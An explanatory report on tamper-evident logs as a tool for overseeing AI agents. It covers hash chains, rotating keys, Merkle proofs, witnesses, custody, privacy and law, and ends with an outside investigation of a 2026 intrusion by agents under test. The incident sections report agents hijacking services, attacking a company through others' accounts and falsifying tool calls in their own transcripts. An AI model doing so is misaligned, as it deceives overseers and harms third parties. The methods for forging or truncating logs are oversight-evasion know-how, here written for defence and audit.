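Each hash depends on the new entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry and their order. If the log has eight entries and the manager alters entry 6, the stored *h*₆ no longer matches the one recomputed from the log. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain.

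But anyone can calculate a hash, so the manager can replace *h*₆, *h*₇ and *h*₈ with new values that make the chain consistent again. To make this detectable, the firm has to give *h*₈, before the change, to somebody the manager can't influence. A short value that fixes the contents of a log in this way is called a commitment. A checker can later recompute the chain from the firm's file and compare the result with the outsider's copy, and the outsider doesn't need to see the entries.

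Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much tampering a hash chain detects without an outside commitment. They used a log of 10,000 entries, each containing the hash of the one before it, and altered or deleted one entry at each of ten positions. Checking the chain revealed the change at nine positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. This 90% detection rate applies only to a forger who leaves the other entries alone, but one who recalculated those entries' hashes would escape detection at every position.

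### Keys that change after every entry

Some machines can't always send out commitments. Schneier and Kelsey's examples include an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank's computer. Such a machine needs a way to protect its entries in case an attacker takes it over between connections. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this goal in 1997 and called it forward integrity, meaning that an attacker who steals the current key should not be able to forge earlier entries.

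The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), which is similar to a signature except that the same secret key both makes and checks it. The wallet and the bank share a starting key, *A*₁. For each entry *j*, the wallet computes a code *Z*ⱼ from the current key and the current value of the hash chain. It then hashes the key to make the next one and overwrites the old key:

*Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ)

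*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

Suppose an attacker takes over the wallet after entry 500. The attacker finds *A*₅₀₁ in its memory and can calculate every later key, but can't run the hash backwards to get *A*₅₀₀. If the attacker changes entry 500 or any earlier entry, its code will therefore be wrong. The bank still has *A*₁, so it can calculate every key and check every code. If the attacker takes over after the wallet writes entry 500 but before it replaces the key, entry 500 is also unprotected.

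In Schneier and Kelsey's full design, the wallet also derives an encryption key from each *A*ⱼ, so an attacker can't read the old entries either. The bank can give a reviewer the encryption keys for a few entries without revealing the rest. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), describes entries from before the takeover as "impossible to undetectably modify or destroy".

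This protection has two limits in disputes between organisations. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, because both use the same key, so a court that relies on the bank's check has to trust the bank. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key can check a signature but not create one. The method also works only if the logging machine was trustworthy at the start. If the engineering firm's manager controlled the firm's server from the first day, the manager could have kept a copy of *A*₁ and rewritten the whole log. Changing the key therefore protects a log well against an intruder or an out-of-control agent, but poorly against an operator who wants to rewrite its own log.

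### An eight-entry tree

A hash chain is also slow to check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a tree, called a Merkle tree.

The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one value is left, which is called the root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses these formulas:

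hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)

hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) also specifies the shape of the tree when the number of entries is not a power of two. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries divide into four and three.

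Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses numbers from 0 to 99. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. (This would be useless for security, because a forger could easily find other numbers that give the same result.) The firm's log has eight entries, whose hashes are in the bottom row of the tree:

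```
                      11
                 /          \
            47                  10
           /  \                /  \
        36      77          26      76
       /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
      24  52  39  80      33  61  18  46
entry  1   2   3   4       5   6   7   8
```

The firm sends the root, 11, to an outsider. The manager later changes entry 6, the release of the twelve rooms, which changes its hash from 61 to 70 and also changes every hash above it. The other hashes stay the same.

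| Entries that the hash covers | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 70 |
| 5–6 | 26 | 89 |
| 5–8 | 10 | 99 |
| 1–8 (the root) | 11 | 34 |

To check entry 6 against the root, a wholesaler's investigator doesn't need the other seven entries. The investigator needs only entry 6 and the three hashes that join it on the way up, which are 33, 76 and 47. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. With the original entry, the calculation gives the root that the outsider holds:

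- 3 × 33 + 7 × 61 = 526, so the hash of entries 5–6 is 26.
- 3 × 26 + 7 × 76 = 610, so the hash of entries 5–8 is 10.
- 3 × 47 + 7 × 10 = 211, so the root is 11.

With the altered entry, the same steps give 89, then 99, then 34. The check fails at the last step because 34 is not 11. It can't fail earlier because the investigator has nothing to compare 89 and 99 with.

An investigator who has the whole altered log but only the root hash of the original can tell that something changed, but not what. With an old copy of the intermediate hashes, the investigator can find the altered entry. The hash of entries 1–4 still matches but the hash of entries 5–8 doesn't, so the change is in the second half. The hash of entries 5–6 also doesn't match, and of those two entries only entry 6 has a different hash.

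Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A tree also lets the firm delete old entries for privacy reasons and still check the remaining ones, as long as it keeps the deleted entries' hashes. But the hashes alone wouldn't show that the firm deleted only what it was supposed to. Crosby and Wallach therefore add to each point in the tree a summary of the entries below it, which lets the log's operator prove that nobody deleted entries outside the agreed rules.

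### Showing that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. A dishonest operator could rewrite the log, calculate a new root and supply valid inclusion proofs for the new version. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a later version contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the outsider had also received a root when the log had only six entries. That root combines the hash of entries 1–4 (47) with the hash of entries 5–6 (26). 3 × 47 + 7 × 26 = 323, and the last two digits give the root, 23. The firm has to show that this six-entry log grew into the eight-entry log with root 11. It sends the hashes 47, 26 and 76. The outsider combines 47 and 26 to get 23, the old root. The outsider then combines 26 and 76 to get 10, and 47 and 10 to get 11, the new root. Both roots are built from 47 and 26, so the first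 six entries are the same in both logs.

If the manager had altered entry 6 in between, the new root would be 34. The manager could send the new hash for entries 5–6, which is 89, but then the old root comes out as 64 instead of 23. If the manager sends the original hash, 26, the old root is correct but the new one comes out as 11 instead of 34. With a real hash function, nobody can find values that produce both roots.

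Consistency proofs are about as short as inclusion proofs. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, Certificate Transparency's method needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

These proofs can make a log tamper-evident even if nobody trusts its operator. In Crosby and Wallach's model, the operator is untrusted from the start, and auditors regularly demand proofs. Each commitment must be checked by at least one auditor, though not every auditor has to check all of them, and at least one auditor must be honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check a certain commitment, it can tamper undetected with the entries that only this commitment covers.

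### Signatures and receipts

An operator can deny having sent a root in an unsigned email, so the email is weak evidence. In Certificate Transparency, the operator signs a statement of the time, the number of entries and the root. If an auditor finds two signed statements with the same number of entries but different roots, the operator can't plausibly disown either. Anyone with the operator's public key can verify this evidence of misconduct.

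The operator also signs a receipt for each entry it accepts, promising to add the entry to the tree within a fixed period. After that period, anyone who holds the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that it broke its promise. An agent's harness could collect such receipts when it sends entries to an outside log.

A log operator may take up to the permitted delay to add a new entry, and may present a signed statement that is just as old. Laurie and colleagues note that someone could therefore use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before it became available for auditing. Similarly, if an agent log allowed a delay of one hour, an entry could stay hidden from auditors for up to two hours.

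### Different versions for different readers

An operator could keep two versions of a log and show one to the firm and the other to the wholesaler. Each version would have its own roots and valid proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting a log at ten positions. The chain and the tree revealed none of the splits, but comparing the roots with publicly posted copies revealed all ten.

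Readers therefore have to compare the signed roots they receive. Clients and auditors can pass roots to each other, a practice called gossip, or the operator can publish each root where everybody sees the same thing. The Certificate Transparency specification does not define a gossip mechanism, and it acknowledges that without one, readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

A witness makes the comparison in advance. It stores the last root it signed, and when the operator presents a new one, it requests a consistency proof. It countersigns the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any root that lacks enough countersignatures.

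Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three countersignatures. Two conflicting versions would need six countersignatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if readers require *q* countersignatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must sign both versions. Requiring four out of five raises this number from one to three, but the log then stops working for readers whenever two witnesses are offline. (Who should act as a witness is a separate question.)

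Schneier and Kelsey proposed a related defence for machines that keep separate logs. Two machines occasionally exchange the latest values of their hash chains, and each writes the other's value into its own log. To rewrite one machine's log without leaving a contradiction, an attacker then has to rewrite the other's as well.

### When the last entries are missing

An intruder who can't change old entries may still be able to delete the newest ones. The deletion is hard to detect because the shortened log is identical to the real log before those entries were added.

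The standard defence is to commit to the number of entries along with the root. If a witness has a signed root for eight entries and the firm produces a log with six, two are missing. This doesn't protect entries written after the last commitment, so the end of the log must also be marked. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine writes a closing record and destroys its current key. An intruder who arrives later can't cut the log short and forge an earlier closing record, because the key needed to forge it no longer exists. Certificate Transparency gives readers the final signed root of a log that has shut down, so that nobody can add to it afterwards.

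A log without a closing record is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering, since a power cut would have the same effect. If the machine sends commitments on a fixed schedule, even when nothing is happening, a missing one shows roughly when the problem began. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an operator could also delay commitments on purpose, and that somebody has to be watching to notice.

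Some earlier systems stored their authentication codes in a way that made missing entries harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found that one of them kept every code in readable form beside the entries, so an attacker could use an old code to make a shortened log look up to date. Their own system prevents this by encrypting the codes it stores.

### When protection begins

Once an independent party receives a commitment, nobody can change, delete or reorder the entries it covers without causing a later check to fail. This guarantee assumes that the hash function is secure, that the independent party is honest and keeps the commitment, and that somebody performs the check. It doesn't cover whether an entry was true or whether the harness recorded every event.

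Entries written since the last commitment are unprotected, unless the machine also uses changing keys. An attacker who takes control of the machine can make it write anything from then on. More frequent commitments shorten the unprotected period, and Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency as a setting that the system's designer can adjust. If a takeover every minute seemed likely, the machine would need to send entries out at least once or twice a minute.

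The roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction of its intrusion averaged about 2.7 a minute. The table applies that rate to three intervals and gives the cost of posting each commitment to a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain. The costs use Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures of about $6.89 per commitment on the main Ethereum network and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it.

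| Interval between commitments | Actions left unprotected, at most | Commitments for the whole intrusion | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on the main network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 3 | 6,480 | $15 | $44,600 |
| 10 minutes | About 27 | 648 | $1.50 | $4,460 |
| 1 hour | About 163 | 108 | $0.25 | $740 |

If the takeover is equally likely at any point in the interval, the average number of unprotected actions is half the number in the table. But agents don't work at a steady pace. An agent that performs 60 actions in one minute could leave all 60 unprotected, even with a commitment every minute. Committing after a fixed number of actions avoids this but leaves long gaps between commitments when the agent is slow. At 2.7 actions a minute, a commitment after every 100 actions would come only about every 37 minutes. It would be safer to send a commitment whenever either a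 time limit or an action limit is reached.

Also using keys that change over time reduces the exposure much further. An attacker who takes over between two hourly commitments could still delete up to an hour's entries, but could convincingly alter or replace only the entry that the machine was writing at the moment of takeover.

### Nitro: recording a busy computer

Each calculation takes little computing power, but an operating system can generate an enormous number of events. Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues built, records 68 types of request that programs make to Linux, such as opening a file.

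The main threat is an intruder who breaks in, takes full control and changes the record of the break-in before the computer has finished saving it. Nitro therefore authenticates each event inside the core of the operating system as soon as it occurs, and then replaces the key. It adds each new code to a running total:

*T*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(*K*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)

Here *K*ᵢ is the key for event *i*, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. A single total takes little space, but by itself it shows only that something in the log has changed, so Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the total. An auditor who finds a mismatch can look for the last saved copy that still matches and rely on the original events up to that point.

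Each processor core has its own key and running total, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. On the 36-core test machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 KB in total, compared with 3.2 MB in one earlier system. A smaller secret is harder to steal through indirect measurements of the machine's behaviour.

The researchers ran seven demanding workloads 30 times each and measured how much log data each system lost because it couldn't keep up.

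| System | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with authentication codes added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

These losses came from overload, not an attack, but they would leave an investigator with the same gaps. A system that loses 98% of its data under heavy load is of little use, however good its cryptography. The results for eAudit also show that adding authentication codes to an existing logger can make it much worse. The researchers report that Nitro put 10 to 25 times less load on the processor than QuickLog2 in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times less with everyday programs such as a web browser.

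A variant called Nitro-R skips repeated events before authenticating them. It removed 88% of the entries in the stress tests and 50% with everyday programs. Its extra saving in processor time is less clear, because the paper's introduction gives an average of 34% but its results give 24% and 11% for the two kinds of test. Skipping repeats also discards some timing information. The researchers recommend the full version for financial systems, government facilities and other places where the log's integrity is especially important.

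Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and it assumes the computer regularly sends its logs to a trusted machine. It also assumes the intruder doesn't have full control at the start, so it is less suited to cases where the operator is a suspect.

### Agent Flight Recorder: recording an agent's actions

Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, records an agent's tool calls instead of the computer's activity. Each entry contains the action the model proposed, the safety rules that applied, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also lists the sources the agent had read, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some developers may forbid customers to log it. This omission would make it much harder for an investigator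 to establish why the agent acted.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and makes a Merkle tree from every 100 of them. It then combines the root of each new tree, *M*ₜ, with the previous commitment:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It posts only *R*ₜ and a link to the previous commitment on the blockchain. If somebody deletes a whole block of 100 entries, the next commitment no longer matches the log. The operator keeps the full entries, encrypted, and can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without exposing the others. However, one higher-level key opens a whole block, and a court might order the operator to hand it over.

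In tests with artificial workloads, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper's abstract describes roughly the same amounts as what the system adds. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a commitment. At these rates, a log of 17,600 actions would take up about 9 MB and require about six seconds of computing, spread over several days.

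The recorder detected every alteration, deletion, reordering and split log in the tests. But detecting the removal of the latest entries after a takeover requires a copy on another machine. Only 38 events came from actual agent runs, all of them programming tasks, and the researchers didn't compare the blockchain with cheaper ways of storing commitments.

They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. If two organisations have agreed in advance on an independent log or timestamping service, that may be cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when the parties never agreed on anyone to trust. Even then, it preserves only the commitment, and if the operator loses the log entries, nobody can recover them from a 32-byte hash.

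### Standards

Certificate Transparency is the most developed standard for tamper-evident logs. Laurie and colleagues describe it as a general mechanism that could record any kind of data. Their 2021 version formally replaced one from 2013, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, classified the new version as experimental. Developers were still supporting the older version in 2025. In the mailing-list discussion *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs*, Valsorda, Westerbaan and others (2025) referred to software for the 2013 version and for a newer design, static-ct-api. They cited the 2021 document for its fuller explanation of consistency proofs.

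Standards for agent logs are at an earlier stage. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an IETF draft for an agent audit format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. They say the draft doesn't include Merkle trees, a way to post commitments on a blockchain, or a published evaluation. With only a hash chain, an operator might have to hand over much of the log to prove a single entry to an outsider.

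## Tamper-evident logs as a means of oversight

Regulators, outside evaluators and a developer's own safety staff can't watch every agent at work, so they need records they can trust. Tamper-evident logs seem to supply such records, so protecting agents' logs should improve oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists the ability to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

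Tamper-evident logs improve oversight only if someone reads them in time to respond. Overseers need reliable records, but they also need the right to see them and the power to act on what they find. A tamper-evident log exposes changes only to someone who holds a cryptographic commitment to its contents that the log's owner can't replace, and it can't show events that the harness never recorded.

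*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful standard for these records. An agent's consequential actions should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. Few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements. In the Lyon case, a log that only the engineering firm can open might satisfy the firm's managers, but it wouldn't help the wholesaler dispute the firm's account.

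### Custody when the developer is under scrutiny

Who should keep the logs depends on who is under suspicion. If it is the agent, the developer's security team can keep them, provided the agent can't reach their copy. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, Wijk and colleagues found that agents' edits to the log files they could reach did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The same arrangement would not prevent tampering by OpenAI, which controlled both the log files and the transcripts.

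If a developer wanted to hide an incident, its options would depend on who held what.

| Custody | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|
| The developer holds the log, the keys and the commitments | Rewrite any entry and recalculate the rest |
| The developer holds the log and the keys, and an outsider holds the commitments | Refuse to produce the entries, or lose them |
| An outsider holds an encrypted copy and the commitments, but only the developer can decrypt the copy | Refuse to decrypt it |
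| An outsider holds an encrypted copy and the commitments, and several parties hold shares of the decryption key | Leave events out of the log in the first place |

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key in 1979. If the key is the number 17, for example, someone picks a random slope, such as 5, and draws a straight line that starts at a height of 17. One step along, the line is at 22, then 27, then 32. The developer gets the first of these points, an archive the second and a regulator the third. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 17. One of them alone can't, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use remainders of very large numbers, so that a single share gives no hint of the key. The archive and the regulator can together open the log without the developer's consent, but neither can browse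 it alone. A developer might reasonably ask for a record of every opening in return.

A witness needs much less trust than an archive, since it receives only a short hash and the number of entries. Even a competitor could serve as a witness, although the number of entries might reveal how heavily the developer uses its agents. The greater risk is that a witness that depends on the developer for income agrees to discard an inconvenient commitment. Using several witnesses, some chosen by customers or regulators, would reduce that risk.

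Records can also disappear when a developer repairs the damage from an incident. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the internal service that its agents had taken over. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that this erased all the messages on an earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date, and had to rely on OpenAI's statement that they were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Replacing a compromised service is ordinary security practice, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did it to destroy evidence. An automatic copy in a separate archive would have let OpenAI replace the service without losing the messages.

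Custody can't solve the problem in the table's last row, because an entry that the harness never wrote can't be preserved. The main remedy is to compare the log with records that the developer doesn't control. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that sites can verify their origin. A site that stores these signed requests has evidence that OpenAI can't delete or easily disown. But this probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the agents in that incident reached it through other people's accounts and a customer's rented workspace.

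### Who reads the log, and how soon?

People can't read all the logs. At five minutes each, a person would need about 20,000 working years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its security-test incidents. Developers therefore use AI models to read most of the logs. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

Having people read a random sample of transcripts is useful mainly for catching common problems. If OpenAI's staff had read one transcript in every thousand during the Hugging Face incident, they would have had about a 70% chance of reading one from at least one of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, but only a 0.1% chance of reading one from any particular agent. Finding a lone agent requires an alarm triggered by its actions or a complaint from whoever it harmed.

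How soon someone must read the log depends on its purpose. A monitor may have only minutes to stop an agent during a break-in, while an operator may have a day to cancel a wrong booking. For a lawsuit, it may be enough that the log still exists a year later. A single log can serve all three purposes, but commitments help most with lawsuits. They add little to a live alarm because the monitor normally reads each entry before anyone has had much time to change it.

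The user may be the person who can review the log most easily. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of what the agent did on their behalf, which they can check afterwards without approving every step. If the employee in the Lyon case had seen the entry "signed in to the wholesaler's system as a former contractor", they might have called the wholesaler the same evening. The harness should write this ledger from the tool calls, because an agent's own summary could omit that entry.

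### What does an unexplained gap justify?

A gap in a log is a reason to investigate, but it is rarely enough to conclude that someone made it deliberately. Suppose somebody tries to conceal something in 1% of agent runs and leaves a gap in half of those, while crashes and resets cause gaps in 2% of the other runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 50 would have deliberate gaps and 198 would have accidental ones, so only about 20% of the gaps would be deliberate.

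Suppose the gap lasts ten minutes in a 24-hour run and covers the minute when the harm occurred. An accidental gap, if equally likely to fall at any time, has about a 0.7% chance of covering that minute. If a deliberate gap covers it 90% of the time, the probability that this gap is deliberate rises to about 97%.

The coincidence is less damning if the harmful action itself tends to crash the machine. If 30% of accidental gaps cover the minute of harm for that reason, the probability is only 43%. Wijk and colleagues found weak circumstantial evidence of something similar, as some resets seem to have followed agents' experiments with tampering. The figures in this example are invented. A real investigator would need to know how often a system's logs break when nothing is wrong, which few operators are likely to have measured.

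US federal courts treat lost data with similar caution. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can remedy the harm the loss causes the other side. It can presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

Oversight bodies can act on a gap in a log without first proving intent. They could require operators to report gaps, explain them by a deadline and preserve the neighbouring records. They might also suspend an agent's access to sensitive systems until they get an explanation. Reporting every gap would be impractical, since a firm with 5,000 runs a day and gaps in 2% of them would have 100 to report each day. It would be better to record the cause of each gap automatically and report only some, such as those that coincide with an alarm, a complaint or the use of administrator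 access.

The penalty for an unexplained gap in the log also matters. If a firm would pay 10,000 euros for missing entries but a million for what those entries would have revealed, it has a strong reason to delete them.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Logs detailed enough to help investigators are also attractive to thieves. In guidance on agents described by Bengio and colleagues, Google warns that logs may contain sensitive inputs and need their own protection. Tamper-evidence does not stop someone from copying a log without changing it, so the entries also need encryption and strict access limits.

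Developers' logs can contain trade secrets. A hash tree lets a developer show an inspector a few entries and prove that they belong to the log without revealing the rest. But if the developer picks the entries, it can mislead the inspector without altering anything. The inspector should choose them, either at random or by time and subject, and the developer should have to mark whatever it withholds.

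Storing logs costs very little compared with analysing them. If the 1,300 or so Hugging Face transcripts averaged five million tokens, at about four bytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $6 a year. Analysing them and the message board took an estimated $400,000 worth of model use. The cost of storage therefore hardly justifies a large developer deleting logs after a month, though privacy may.

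For a small operator, the main burdens are probably staff time and key management. An engineering firm that books a few hotel rooms a week could reasonably send a daily commitment to an outside timestamping service and keep its full logs for a few months. It doesn't need five witnesses. An agent that can change other companies' systems should have more frequent commitments and a separate copy of the log.

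### Erasing personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The designer of an append-only log can still make erasure possible by keeping personal data outside the part that nobody may change.

Hashing alone does not keep a log entry secret if there are few enough possible entries to try them all. Suppose an entry consists of an employee's name, a date and a destination. With 500 employees, 365 dates and 200 cities, there are 36.5 million possible entries. An ordinary computer can hash them all within about a minute and find the one that matches the logged hash.

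The usual solution is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it:

1. The harness stores the entry and its random number in an ordinary database, and puts only the hash of the two in the append-only log.
2. To erase the entry, the operator deletes both the entry and the random number.
3. The hash stays in the log, so the proofs for all the other entries still work. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses against it.
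4. The operator adds a new entry recording which item it erased, when and on what legal ground, without repeating the personal data.

Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying that key has much the same effect. Either method fails if a forgotten backup contains the random number or the key. Some data protection authorities might still regard the remaining hash as personal data, particularly if other records link it to a person.

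The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. These exceptions matter because an erasure request could itself be anti-forensic. The contractor in the Lyon case, who was wrongly suspected, might reasonably want their name removed from the wholesaler's log. But the entry with that name, together with the browser company's records, is the best evidence that the contractor was not involved. The wholesaler should probably restrict access to the entry until the dispute is over and then erase it.

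### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but most of the relevant ones don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit decisions and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

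| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The same providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using such systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
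| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases | In practice, probably the same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

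The postponement doesn't cover Article 73, which is in a different chapter. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are postponed, so it probably has little effect until those rules apply. Machinery will follow a separate route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the duties in Articles 19 and 73, among others, into the rules for machines, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

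A six-month minimum retention period would improve on routine deletion after 30 days. A victim who noticed the harm after 72 days, as long as Anthropic took to find the false police tip, might still find the log. Article 21, also postponed, will allow a regulator to demand these logs from the provider. Article 73 also matters for anti-forensics, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's causes.

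None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log. Bengio and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident audit trails, but the EU and Chinese rules they quote mention only recording and auditing events. The AI Act's general cybersecurity requirement might indirectly support protecting the logs, and technical standards could make that protection explicit. For now, tamper-evidence is better described as a recommendation than as a legal requirement.

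A system can go on sale without anyone outside the provider checking its logging. In the text of the Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system assess their own compliance. The exception is biometric systems, for which some providers have to involve an outside body.

The Act's logging duties would also not cover the main incidents of 2026. The duties apply to high-risk uses, which don't include booking hotel rooms, so they wouldn't apply to the Lyon agent. The Hugging Face attack came from tests of an unreleased model and a public one, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

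California's law comes closer, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that falsified their transcripts were being tested on hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether their small experiments materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer would have to judge this before deciding whether to report.

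The reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or determines that it has occurred, so a company that doesn't read its logs may never have a deadline to meet. If the false police tip had fallen under a 15-day rule, Anthropic would have complied by notifying the police nine days after finding it, although 81 days had passed since the event. A duty to review logs within a fixed time would close this loophole, but none of these rules contains one.

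US federal work on agents' identities and audit trails is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software agents. In it, the centre asked how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. A concept paper is only the start of a project, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

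### Six days at OpenAI

No law gave outsiders a right to examine the Hugging Face transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues depended on an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement, signed off on 29 July 2026, set seven questions on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the question on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the agents' later attack on its infrastructure.

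The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for two days each, and the extra visits changed the findings. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of them. They warned OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the analysis with about 300 messages, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set.

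The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls in their transcripts, so a report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the most important facts about the evidence. Hashing each of the roughly 285 original transcripts could have shown that nobody had altered them, but not that they covered less than a third of the activity. The sampling test revealed the missing coverage because the message board was a separate record.

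OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. The redactions also prevent readers from fully checking how much of the record was lost. One calculation suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The investigators think the true figure is 3–4%, partly for reasons that OpenAI redacted. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

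Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also thought it unacceptable that the investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity and had to rely on another model that had taken part. Some argued that the work was not independent at all, since OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the investigators next time. They wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes under its own legal powers.

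Wijk and colleagues are more favourable, describing OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and calling the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. They acknowledge that the possibility of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The work was independent in some ways, despite the claim that it was not independent at all. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and they published findings that embarrassed the company, such as the falsified transcripts. They also disclosed the limits of their access in enough detail for critics to criticize those limits. But the critics are right that the investigators depended on OpenAI, because a developer that can decline to invite investigators back has some influence over them even if it redacts nothing.

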